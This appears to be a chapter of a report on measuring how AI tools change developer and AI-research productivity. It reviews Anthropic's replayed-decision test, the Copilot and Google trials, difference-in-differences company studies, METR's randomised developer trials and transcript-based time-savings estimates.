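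In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher went in a direction that led the work astray before it got back on track. It cut the record just before that moment, showed a model the earlier part and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

For example, suppose a training run keeps crashing and the researcher spends two hours looking for a memory fault. The cause turns out to be a damaged data file. A model given only the work done before those two hours might suggest checking whether the crashes always happen at the same point in the data. The judge, given the cause, would prefer that suggestion.

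Anthropic collected 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

The sample includes only moments when the researcher chose badly, so the 64% does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. If a researcher and a model had equally good judgement, and each independently chose a good next step 80% of the time, the model would still choose well in 80% of the moments when the researcher chose badly. It would therefore win about 80% of the comparisons in a sample selected this way.

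Anthropic points out that this is not a like-for-like comparison. It ran the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If 10% of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong, the model would have the better step in about 24% of decisions at these two rates. If half were detours, it would have the better step in about 42%. However, many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and when the judge does not prefer the model's step, the two steps may be equally good.

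Anthropic ran the second test to check whether the judge was biased, and the low figure shows that the judge does not simply favour whatever Claude writes. Hindsight could still distort both results. The judge has information about what happened after the researcher's step but not after the model's, which nobody carried out. It therefore compares an untried plan with a known detour in the first set and with a known success in the second. Carrying out some of the suggested steps would be a better check, at least where the old experiment can still be run.

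The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone. Both models were tested on the same moments and against the same human choices, so the selection of moments cannot easily explain the difference. Success rates in everyday agent sessions are harder to compare because the mix of work changes from month to month.

The gain is about 17 of the 129 moments. If the two results were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 1 to 25 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models were tested on the same moments. So the newer model probably proposes steps that the judge rates higher. Some of the gain could come from more persuasive writing, which a judge from the same family of models might favor. The test is moderately good evidence that models are getting better at recovering from a wrong turn within an investigation, but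 it provides no evidence about whether they would choose the right investigation.

Anthropic argues that everyday research is largely a chain of such next steps, so the trend would matter even if models never become good at choosing projects. But in the replay, a model makes only one decision, working from a record that a person and an agent built together. In a full investigation, each decision would depend on the model's own earlier ones, and small errors could accumulate.

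### What real tasks fix and what they leave out

Building tests from real engineering records largely solves the problem of artificial tasks, so a high score on a test built from OpenAI's research bugs is better evidence of useful research skill than a high score on puzzles of similar length.

Scoring remains difficult. OpenAI notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests often fit that change too closely to score other solutions fairly. Human reviewers can recognise a good solution that looks different from the original, but they are slow and expensive, and METR's maintainers rejected a third of the code that their own projects had merged. A judge model is cheaper but has its own biases. For new tests, OpenAI favours privately written tasks with trained human graders, despite the extra cost. Such tasks are harder to leak, but they have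 to be invented, so they lose some of the realism of tasks taken from past work.

The records also leave out much of what people knew. An issue on a public project is often part of a long exchange between contributors and maintainers, and inside a company some of that exchange happens in conversation. A model given only the written description may fail because it lacks a fact that, in real use, it could get in a minute by asking anyone on the team.

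The choice of items is the hardest problem to fix, because only some work leaves a record that can become a test. Each SWE-bench item is built from a resolved issue and a pull request with tests, and OpenAI's debugging test uses bugs that researchers eventually found. Bugs that nobody noticed are missing, as are experiments that people wisely decided not to run. For every item, somebody has already established that there is a problem and that it has a solution, which can be a large part of research.

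The items also go out of date as engineers' work changes. A collection of pull requests from 2024 reflects what engineers did when they wrote most of the code themselves. Engineers who can hand such tasks to an agent may spend their time on other work, including projects that nobody would have attempted before. A model could then solve every item in the collection while the engineers remained just as busy, and only records of their current work would show what they were doing.

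## Company field studies that count pull requests, tickets and reviews

Researchers can use engineering logs to measure how an AI tool changes engineers' current work if a comparable group works without the tool. Random assignment is the most reliable way to form that group.

### The Copilot trials

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran such trials of GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when the tool suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the data in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. The results are mainly of historical interest because the trials predate coding agents, but later studies have had the same difficulties.

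Microsoft gave access to a random half of 1,746 developers, assigning some individually and others by team. Accenture gave access to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia. The manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers but randomised the dates, so some teams started six weeks before others. Cui and colleagues counted each developer's weekly pull requests, commits and builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program).

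At Microsoft, only 8.5% of developers given access to Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails five months later raised the share to 42.5%. Soon afterwards, Microsoft ended the trial early because the control group was asking for Copilot too. Over the first 29 weeks, developers with access made 3.9% more pull requests than the control group. To estimate the effect on people who used the tool, Cui and colleagues in effect divided this difference by the gap in adoption between the groups. This raised the estimate to 22%, but it also raised the standard error from 3.8 percentage points to 22.

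The main estimate pools the three companies and gives more weight to weeks when the adoption gap was large. Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture had abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including that trial's incomplete data lowers the pooled figure to 21%.

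At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 39% among developers who had joined more recently and by 13% among those who had been there longer. They rose by 40% among junior staff and by 7% among senior staff. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these results only weakly support the popular conclusion that AI helps beginners most.

Weekly counts are very noisy because most developers at these companies completed no pull requests in a typical week. A short trial can therefore miss a real effect. *Dear Diary* (2024) describes a three-week randomised trial of Copilot. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) lists it among the trials that found no significant change in merged pull requests.

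### Google's single task

Google avoided much of this noise by giving everyone the same task. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 96 Google engineers to work with or without three AI features, the most advanced of which edited code on request. The engineers had to add a service that logged messages from a fictional product, starting from ten files and 474 lines of unfamiliar code. They were finished when all the tests passed. Google's logs recorded how long each engineer spent in the editor and related tools.

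The engineers took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without. After adjusting for seniority and daily coding hours, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, a task speed-up of about 1.27. The 95% interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more.

Google's standard error was about 14 percentage points, not much larger than the 10 points that Cui and colleagues obtained with fifty times as many people. Everyone in Google's study did the same work, and those assigned to AI were told to turn it on. Nobody could improve the result by choosing easier jobs or splitting one change into several. The logs also measured working time directly, unlike a pull request count.

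But the study covers only one task, however many engineers take part, and AI might save more time on another task, or none. Paradis and colleagues kept the task under three hours and gave it a definite end, while much real work has no obvious solution. Nobody had to review the code, and the trial could not show what engineers would do with the time they saved. Google was also evaluating its own tools. The trial is better evidence than the weekly counts are that AI speeds up a given piece of coding, but much weaker evidence about a company's total output.

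### Staggered roll-outs

By 2025 few companies could still find a control group of developers who worked without AI. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) explains that Microsoft did not run another trial because removing Copilot from a random group would disrupt their work, push them towards other tools, and measure the effect of losing a familiar tool. METR's trial with open-source developers, which found that early-2025 tools slowed them down by 19%, needed volunteers who would do some tasks without AI.

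When a company rolls out a coding agent to teams at different times, the teams still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Suppose one team starts using the agent in March and another in June. Between February and April, the first team goes from 40 pull requests a month to 52, and the second goes from 40 to 44. The second team shows roughly what would have happened without the agent, so the estimated effect is an 18% increase, from 44 to 52. Once the second team starts in June, a team that is still waiting can replace it as the comparison. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

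Comparing the two teams works only if they would have followed the same trend without the agent. Random starting dates, like the manufacturer's, make that likely. But teams usually choose when to start, and a team may adopt an agent in the same month it begins a new project with plenty of easy code to write. Checking that the teams had similar trends beforehand would not reveal this.

The comparison group can also include teams that already use AI tools. If the benefit grows with practice, a team that adopted early is still improving when a later team starts, so comparing the two understates the later team's gain. In public projects, it is often unclear who has adopted the tools. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) dates adoption from the first month with a pull request that shows traces of an agent, so a project whose developers used an agent without leaving traces would look like a non-user.

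The Copilot trials show how much randomisation can matter. Cui and colleagues also analysed the same companies with difference-in-differences. At Microsoft, that method gave an 8% increase in pull requests, while the randomised comparison gave 27%. At Accenture, the figures were 53% and 18%. The randomised estimates are too imprecise to prove the difference-in-differences estimates wrong. But the gaps run in opposite directions, so there is no standard correction for studies without randomisation.

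### Coding agents in company logs

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago produced an early and widely quoted figure for coding agents by studying organisations that use the code editor Cursor. These organisations merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor introduced its agent, according to the website Plushcap's summary of a blog post by Cursor's maker. Developers with more experience accepted more of the agent's code, which contrasts with the Copilot result, although accepting more code doesn't necessarily mean getting more done. Cursor's maker sells the tool, but its president was cautious about the finding, and the trade publication LeadDev quotes him as saying that no single definitive metric exists for AI's economic impact on software engineering.

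Heilman and colleagues tracked 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025 and compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks when they did not use it, for the same time spent coding and browsing. Engineers might use Copilot more in weeks when they are productive for other reasons. Use of Copilot in Word, Teams and similar programs did not predict pull requests, which counts against general enthusiasm for AI as the explanation. Team deadlines are also an unlikely explanation, because an engineer's use barely predicted teammates' output.

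In a third check, engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks when they used the tool heavily. Heilman and colleagues take this as evidence that engineers were not just writing more code by reviewing less. This result is harder to interpret than the others, because a tool that mainly helps to write code should help less with reviewing, and writing and reviewing would both rise if these were weeks when everything went well.

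Microsoft then introduced two command-line agents, Claude Code and its own Copilot CLI, in early 2026. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used data from engineers who used neither tool to predict how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without them. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the roll-out had happened three months earlier and found a change of −1.1%, close to the expected zero. These engineers already had AI in their editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding an agent, and the total effect of AI could be larger. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their work.

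The gain lasted. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference well within the margin of error. Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast this with *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), a difference-in-differences study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, which found that the early gain had disappeared by the third month. Agents had improved between the two studies, and the open-source study averaged over whole projects, including less enthusiastic users who joined later.

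*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the longest record, covering 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, when active developers opened 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

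Estimates of how much of this was due to AI depend heavily on the statistical method. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then increased further with use. Comparing developers within each calendar month, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to a developer's own adoption and use. The rest of the increase affected all developers at about the same time, and could include the effects of better models and automated reviewers as well as changes unrelated to AI. They conclude that AI's total effect lies between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold. The lower limit is uncertain, because two other methods, which use only developers who have not yet adopted AI as controls, give average gains from adoption of 14% and 18%. Those methods probably understate a gain that builds up over time.

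Developers can game a public target, so He and colleagues checked whether they had split their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The added work included more features, but bug fixes grew fastest. Without tickets, He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

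### Between writing code and releasing it

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at several stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI now might be using it privately. With autocomplete and agents together, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50% and software releases by 30%. Part of the gap between commits and releases comes from the method. MIT Sloan notes that the study did not calculate an effect on releases for unattended agents, because they cannot release software themselves. With those agents excluded from both figures, commits still rose by 140%, far more than releases.

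Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review. If the amount arriving from the previous stage is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, output is multiplied by

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on the work arriving from the previous stage, and σ measures how easily more of that work can replace human effort. The estimate of σ is 0.25, so extra code replaces very little human effort. If θ is one half, for illustration, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%. Adding even more code can't raise output further. A company could escape this limit by moving people to the later stages or automating them.

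At the company with the doubling target, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which does not reflect these changes in review.

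### Measures of review, rework and defects

Review time is usually measured from when a pull request is opened, or first reviewed by a person, until it is merged. At this company, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. Public projects on GitHub show the reverse. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every quarter studied. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds the same in every month, but also that agents' pull requests more often got no review. A pull request can merge quickly because it is good or because nobody read it, so merge times mean little without the share of pull requests that people reviewed.

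Rework is the work of correcting a change, either during review or after the merge. AI-labelled pull requests at the company attracted 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. Other people may also have to do some of the rework later. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compares programming languages that Copilot officially supported with others, and attributes the drop in productivity to code that was harder to maintain.

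Reverted changes are easy to count. Their share of all pull requests at the company fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But each developer opened so many more pull requests that reverts per developer still rose about 1.4-fold. Counting reverts misses faults that engineers fix with a new change and faults that nobody has noticed yet. Defect tickets record more of these faults, but they arrive late, and someone has to trace each one to the change that caused it. More thorough testing can also increase the number of defect tickets while the software improves.

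Tickets also connect code to its purpose. Suppose a team delivers ten features a month, and each feature takes four pull requests that need two hours of careful review each. The team also merges 60 small fixes a month that need 40 minutes of review each. Features take 80 hours of review and fixes take 40, which together use all the time the reviewers have.

The team then adopts a coding agent and writes 50% more of everything, or 60 feature pull requests and 90 small fixes a month. The reviewers still have 120 hours. They skim all 90 fixes at about 27 minutes each, which again takes 40 hours. They spend the other 80 hours on 40 feature pull requests, as before. Merged pull requests rise 30%, from 100 to 130, but the team still delivers ten features.

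The other 20 feature pull requests join a queue each month. After three months the queue holds 60, and a new pull request waits about six weeks for review. The company could see the problem in the waiting times or the feature tickets, but not in a count of all closed tickets, which would rise from 70 to 100 if each small fix also closes a ticket. If the engineers spent 40 of the hours they had saved on reviewing features, the team would deliver 15 features a month. The agent would be the same in both cases, so the company could not learn from a study that measured only the agent's effect on merged pull requests whether it was getting anything for its money.

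### Ordinary software work and AI research

In an update on its own experiments, METR calls AI's effect on developer productivity an important input to the acceleration of AI research and development. Much of the work at AI companies is similar to the work in the company studies. Their engineers also maintain data pipelines, repair broken tests and wait for colleagues to review their code, and the company studies are reasonable evidence for this kind of work.

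These field studies are less useful for predicting the size of the gain. At the company with the doubling target, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Code for a new experiment is probably more like the newer repositories, and code for a long-established training system is probably more like the older ones. Staff at AI companies may also use agents more heavily than most engineers and get better models sooner, in which case figures from ordinary companies would be too low for them.

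Faster coding does not shorten the experiments. Suppose a researcher needs a working day to write a filter that removes duplicate pages, and the two versions of her model then train for a week. If an agent writes the filter in an hour, she has her answer after just over seven days instead of eight. Even if 24% more merged pull requests, as at Microsoft, meant 24% more useful work from every researcher, research and development would go about 13% faster on the same computing power, according to Redwood Research's rough model.

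Pull requests are a poorer measure of output in research than in ordinary software development, because an experiment can settle an important question without producing code worth keeping. Counting completed experiments would be better, but someone would still have to judge which results changed what the company did next.

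## METR's trial with open-source developers

A team's count of pull requests can go up because developers split their work differently or take on other work. METR avoided this problem in a 2025 trial by having developers list their tasks before it randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. In the trial, AI made experienced developers slower, although they believed it was making them faster. When METR tried to repeat the trial later that year, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

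### How the trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited regular contributors to large, established projects. Fifty-one people answered an initial survey, METR narrowed the group to about 20, and 16 took part. Becker told McKenzie in *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* that their projects included the machine-learning libraries scikit-learn and Transformers and the Haskell compiler. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on them for an average of five years and made about 1,500 commits each. METR paid them $150 an hour.

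Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. One task was to fix a sentence-splitting function that treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.

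For tasks in the AI group, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most worked in Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For the other tasks, they had to avoid all generative AI, including autocomplete based on a language model. They submitted each change for the project's usual review and reported how long they had worked before and after the review. They typically recorded their screens too. METR's researchers labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of these recordings, 29% of the total working time, at a resolution of about ten seconds.

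The developers finished 136 tasks in the AI group and 110 in the other. Tasks in the AI group took 34% longer on average, but this simple comparison exaggerates the effect. By chance, the AI group contained slightly bigger tasks, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 in the other group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

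where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The last term, ε, covers everything else that affects the time. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the result of the flip could not influence them. The percentage change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. Using logarithms also keeps a few very long tasks from dominating the result.

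### Slower work that felt faster

The corrected estimate was that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, which is a task speed-up of 0.84.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. METR also gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts a detailed description of the trial and offered them money for accurate predictions of the result. The economists expected a time saving of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%. Even after finishing all their tasks, the developers estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

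The evidence for this gap is much stronger than the evidence for a slowdown. The interval for the slowdown starts at only 2%, and one of the alternative methods that Becker and colleagues tried, which allows for differences between developers, gives a somewhat wider interval, so AI may have had no effect on these developers' speed. But a saving of 20% is far outside the interval. METR (2025) considered presenting only the gap between expectations and results, which would have been a safer headline, but the paper states the slowdown outright.

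The developers judged their tasks reasonably well in other ways. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time. They seem to have known which tasks suited AI without knowing how much it helped.

A developer who finishes a task with AI doesn't see how long it would have taken without it. Each developer in the trial completed about 15 tasks of very different lengths, roughly half of them with AI, so even one who reviewed the recorded times would have struggled to notice a 19% difference. McKenzie adds that programmers often lose track of time when absorbed in their work. Some participants found working with AI easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Perhaps they mistook easier work for faster work, but the trial did not test this.

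These developers were better placed than most people to judge AI's effect, because they timed every task and noted where AI had helped. Becker concludes in the interview with McKenzie that asking researchers how much AI speeds them up is not a reliable way to measure the acceleration of AI research.

### Where the time went

The screen recordings show that developers with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output, and had somewhat more time with no visible activity on screen than when working without AI. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, which would be about 11 and 5 minutes of a 119-minute task.

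Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not tell for the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to establish any single explanation.

One of the five factors is the developers' optimism. Nobody had to use AI, so developers who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the code and starting again by hand. Developers reported that AI did worse in large and complex codebases, and that it lacked knowledge nobody had written down. One developer knew, for instance, that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case in older data.

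The remaining explanation is that the developers already knew their code very well. AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task. It seemed more useful when they were learning something new. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) for the first time, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI.

A simple calculation shows how unreliable help can slow an expert down. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, and trying AI first costs c minutes of instructing, waiting and checking. If AI succeeds with probability p and the developer otherwise does the task by hand, the expected time is

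c + (1 − p)·T

and AI saves time only if p is greater than c/T. For an expert who needs 100 minutes by hand and spends 30 on the attempt, AI has to succeed more than 30% of the time. At a success rate of 20%, the expected time is 110 minutes. A newcomer who needs 300 minutes by hand and also spends 30 on the attempt would gain at any success rate above 10%. The same model could therefore help a newcomer and slow down an expert on the same task. In practice, a failed attempt may still teach the developer something useful, and a successful one may still need cleaning up.

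### Objections to the result

The trial had only sixteen developers, and they were not a random sample of programmers. Each did about eight tasks with AI and seven without, so the estimate for any one developer is extremely uncertain, although three quarters of the individual estimates showed a slowdown. A single task is also weak evidence of AI's effect, which has to be judged from the average over many tasks. One developer expected a batch of tests to take an hour and spent more than four on it, using an agent that repeatedly failed to match the style of neighbouring tests. The same developer finished a bug fix without AI in six minutes, having expected it to take 20.

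A common objection is that the developers had too little practice with the tools. Nearly all had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave every developer a short live training session and occasional tips. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference to the result.

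The original analysis found a speed-up of about 25% for the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. After publication, a second developer realised he had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks brings the estimated speed-up for experienced users to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether hundreds of hours of practice would help, and Becker and colleagues leave that possibility open.

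Paying developers by the hour gave them no reason to hurry, but this applied equally with and without AI. Becker and colleagues rejected a bonus for each completed task because it might have led developers to split their tasks or lower their standards. For the tasks with recordings, self-reported times give a slowdown of 24%, close to the 25% calculated from the length of the recordings.

In the labelled recordings, developers used AI on three of the 54 tasks where it was not allowed, and did not use it on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. Both would tend to make AI's effect look smaller than it was, whether it sped developers up or slowed them down. Developers did not finish seven tasks in the group without AI and six in the group with it. Among developers who finished all their tasks, the slowdown was 21%.

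Developers may have done more within each task when they had AI. With AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, although the difference was not statistically significant. However, developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work were the main cause of the slowdown.

The choice of tasks is harder to defend. At least one participant left out tasks that seemed important or daunting, to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Large, open-ended work was also difficult to divide into two-hour tasks. If AI would have helped more with these kinds of work than with the tasks included, the trial missed some of AI's benefits.

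Becker and colleagues limit their conclusion to experienced developers using early-2025 tools on large projects they know well. They consider substantial speed-ups plausible in small new projects and unfamiliar code. Much of an AI company's work on new experiments is closer to those settings than to maintaining a ten-year-old library. The trial is better evidence about engineers who maintain a company's long-established training code, although these engineers now have far stronger tools than the developers in the trial had.

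### Why benchmarks suggested otherwise

People who followed benchmarks had good reason to expect a speed-up, because models' time horizons were growing quickly. Earlier trials, including Google's, had also found that AI helped. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, developers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI, though this is an easy task for AI because language models' training data probably contain many similar servers.

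The developers' familiarity with their projects could explain much of the conflict. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If the same ratio applied here, a task that took these developers two hours would take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, far beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon. But that ratio is probably too high for these projects, since an agent running the same model passed the tests on 38% of a sample of the trial's tasks.

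Standards for finished work probably matter more. None of that agent's code that METR read was ready to merge, and a benchmark that runs only automated tests does not count the time a person would spend fixing such code or checking failed attempts. A model can therefore score well on benchmarks and still slow down a maintainer.

The trial and the benchmarks may also both be accurate, but for different kinds of work. Many benchmark tasks are self-contained, which suits AI, while the tasks in this trial suited its developers unusually well. Real jobs include both kinds, so the overall gain depends on the mix. Programmers' enthusiastic reports at the time are weaker evidence than either, because the trial shows how wrong such impressions can be.

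Field experiments also have an advantage once models saturate the benchmarks. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Becker points out that a measured speed-up can keep rising, for example from twofold to fivefold. But measuring a fivefold speed-up requires developers willing to do some of their work five times more slowly.

### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were becoming common. It collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The 47 new ones worked on a wider range of projects, some small or recently started. METR cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50.

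Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives an overall reduction in time of about 6%, which is compatible with no effect.

The change from 19% more time to 18% less is too large for chance to explain easily, although only ten of the original 16 developers returned. If the explanations from the first trial are right, AI should help more in small, new projects, so the small effect for new developers is surprising. But both groups' results are imprecise, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

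Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published these figures in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* but warned that they are unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to do half of their work without AI. Those developers were probably the ones who expected to gain most from it. The lower pay of $50 an hour made the problem worse because it compensated developers less for giving up a useful tool.

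METR (2026) reports that between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 60 minutes by hand. With AI, six of them would take 57 minutes each and the other four only 15. Doing all ten with AI would take 402 minutes instead of 600, a saving of 33%. But she doesn't want to risk having to do the last four by hand, so she submits only the first six. Coin flips decide which of those six she can use AI on, and the trial correctly finds a saving of 5% on them. Collecting more data on tasks like these six would not reveal the other 28 percentage points.

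If she had withheld only one of the four, the trial would still have found a saving of 28%. The size of the bias therefore depends on how many tasks developers withheld and how much AI would have helped with them. METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias. But the developers who rely most on AI are also the ones whose experience matters most for predicting what will happen at AI companies.

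Developers could also remove tasks after the coin flip. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If three tasks would take 60, 60 and 180 minutes without AI, and the developer gives up on the longest, the average time without AI falls from 100 minutes to 60, which makes AI look less useful than it was.

Agents made it harder to measure how long a task took. A developer might spend 10 minutes giving an agent instructions, work on something else for 50 minutes, and then spend 10 minutes checking the result. The task took 20 minutes of her attention but 70 minutes by the clock. If she reports 70 minutes for a task that would have taken her an hour by hand, AI appears to have slowed her down when it actually saved her 40 minutes of work. Developers may have counted this time differently.

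METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the benefit to these developers, and that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. Both conclusions are reasonable, but some problems could make the estimates too high. Some developers chose different kinds of task because they had agents, so the time saved on those tasks may exaggerate the value of what they produced. Others said that the quality of their code, tests or documentation differed with and without AI, which could bias the comparison either way. The second trial is evidence against a continuing large slowdown, but it does not show whether the typical speed-up was small or large.

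### Measuring without the old control group

METR listed six ways to continue. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly pay more, so that fewer people refuse or drop out. This keeps the comparison with work done without AI, but becomes more expensive as AI improves. At $50 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 hours without it costs $100 to observe in the AI group and $1,000 in the other.

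METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers could then no longer withhold particular tasks to avoid doing them without AI, but even more of them might refuse to join. The trial would also need many more participants, because differences in skill between developers would no longer cancel out as they do when each developer works both with and without AI.

A third design gives every developer the same task. This prevents developers from holding back the tasks where AI helps most, but, as in Google's trial, the work is no longer their own. Randomised trials of AI assistance are still possible in some settings. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports one with 52 developers, in which those with AI assistance scored lower on a comprehension test. But that trial's main finding is about what developers learned,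 and it does not replace a measurement of how much faster they do their ordinary work.

The other three options do not require anyone to give up AI. METR plans to keep building benchmarks of what agents can do alone, to study records of how developers use AI, and to ask people more careful questions. One early study of such records, based on coding-agent transcripts from seven METR staff, estimated time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks they did with AI. METR (2026) treats this estimate as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

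Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median speed-up of 3x but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the first trial, or they may do different work. The survey had no control group, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations or show how accurate anyone's estimate was.

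METR has since tried the fixed-task design without requiring anyone to work without AI. In the pilot with the fine-tuning script, published in November 2026, METR found that people using the newer Claude model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This is a substantial gain between two models, and the design does not allow participants to withhold tasks. But making code faster has a clear numerical goal, and models have improved especially quickly on such tasks, so the gain may be smaller in other research work. METR could repeat the comparison with each new model and multiply the ratios to track progress over time, but the product would still not measure the speed-up over working without AI.

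## Estimating time saved from coding-agent transcripts

Transcripts of coding-agent sessions let researchers estimate time savings without asking anyone to give up AI. Developers produce them during ordinary work, on tasks they choose. But transcripts contain only the work done with AI, so researchers have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. Because there are thousands of transcripts to read, they use a language model to make these estimates.

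METR tried this in February 2026 on 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, which seven of its technical staff had generated the month before. The result is a time savings factor:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

This is a task speed-up for a whole day's tasks at once, and it covers only the tasks that people did with the agent.

### From a day of sessions to one number

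To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, GPT-4o first shortens each transcript by summarising what the agent did, but keeps the code changes. GPT-5 then judges which requests succeeded and estimates how long an experienced engineer who already knew the context would need to produce the same output. Requests that the user rejected or abandoned count as zero. So does work that exists only because of the agent, such as writing its instruction files or fixing trivial bugs it introduced.

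METR calculates the time spent with AI from timestamps, by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. A window counts once even if the person typed to two agents in it.

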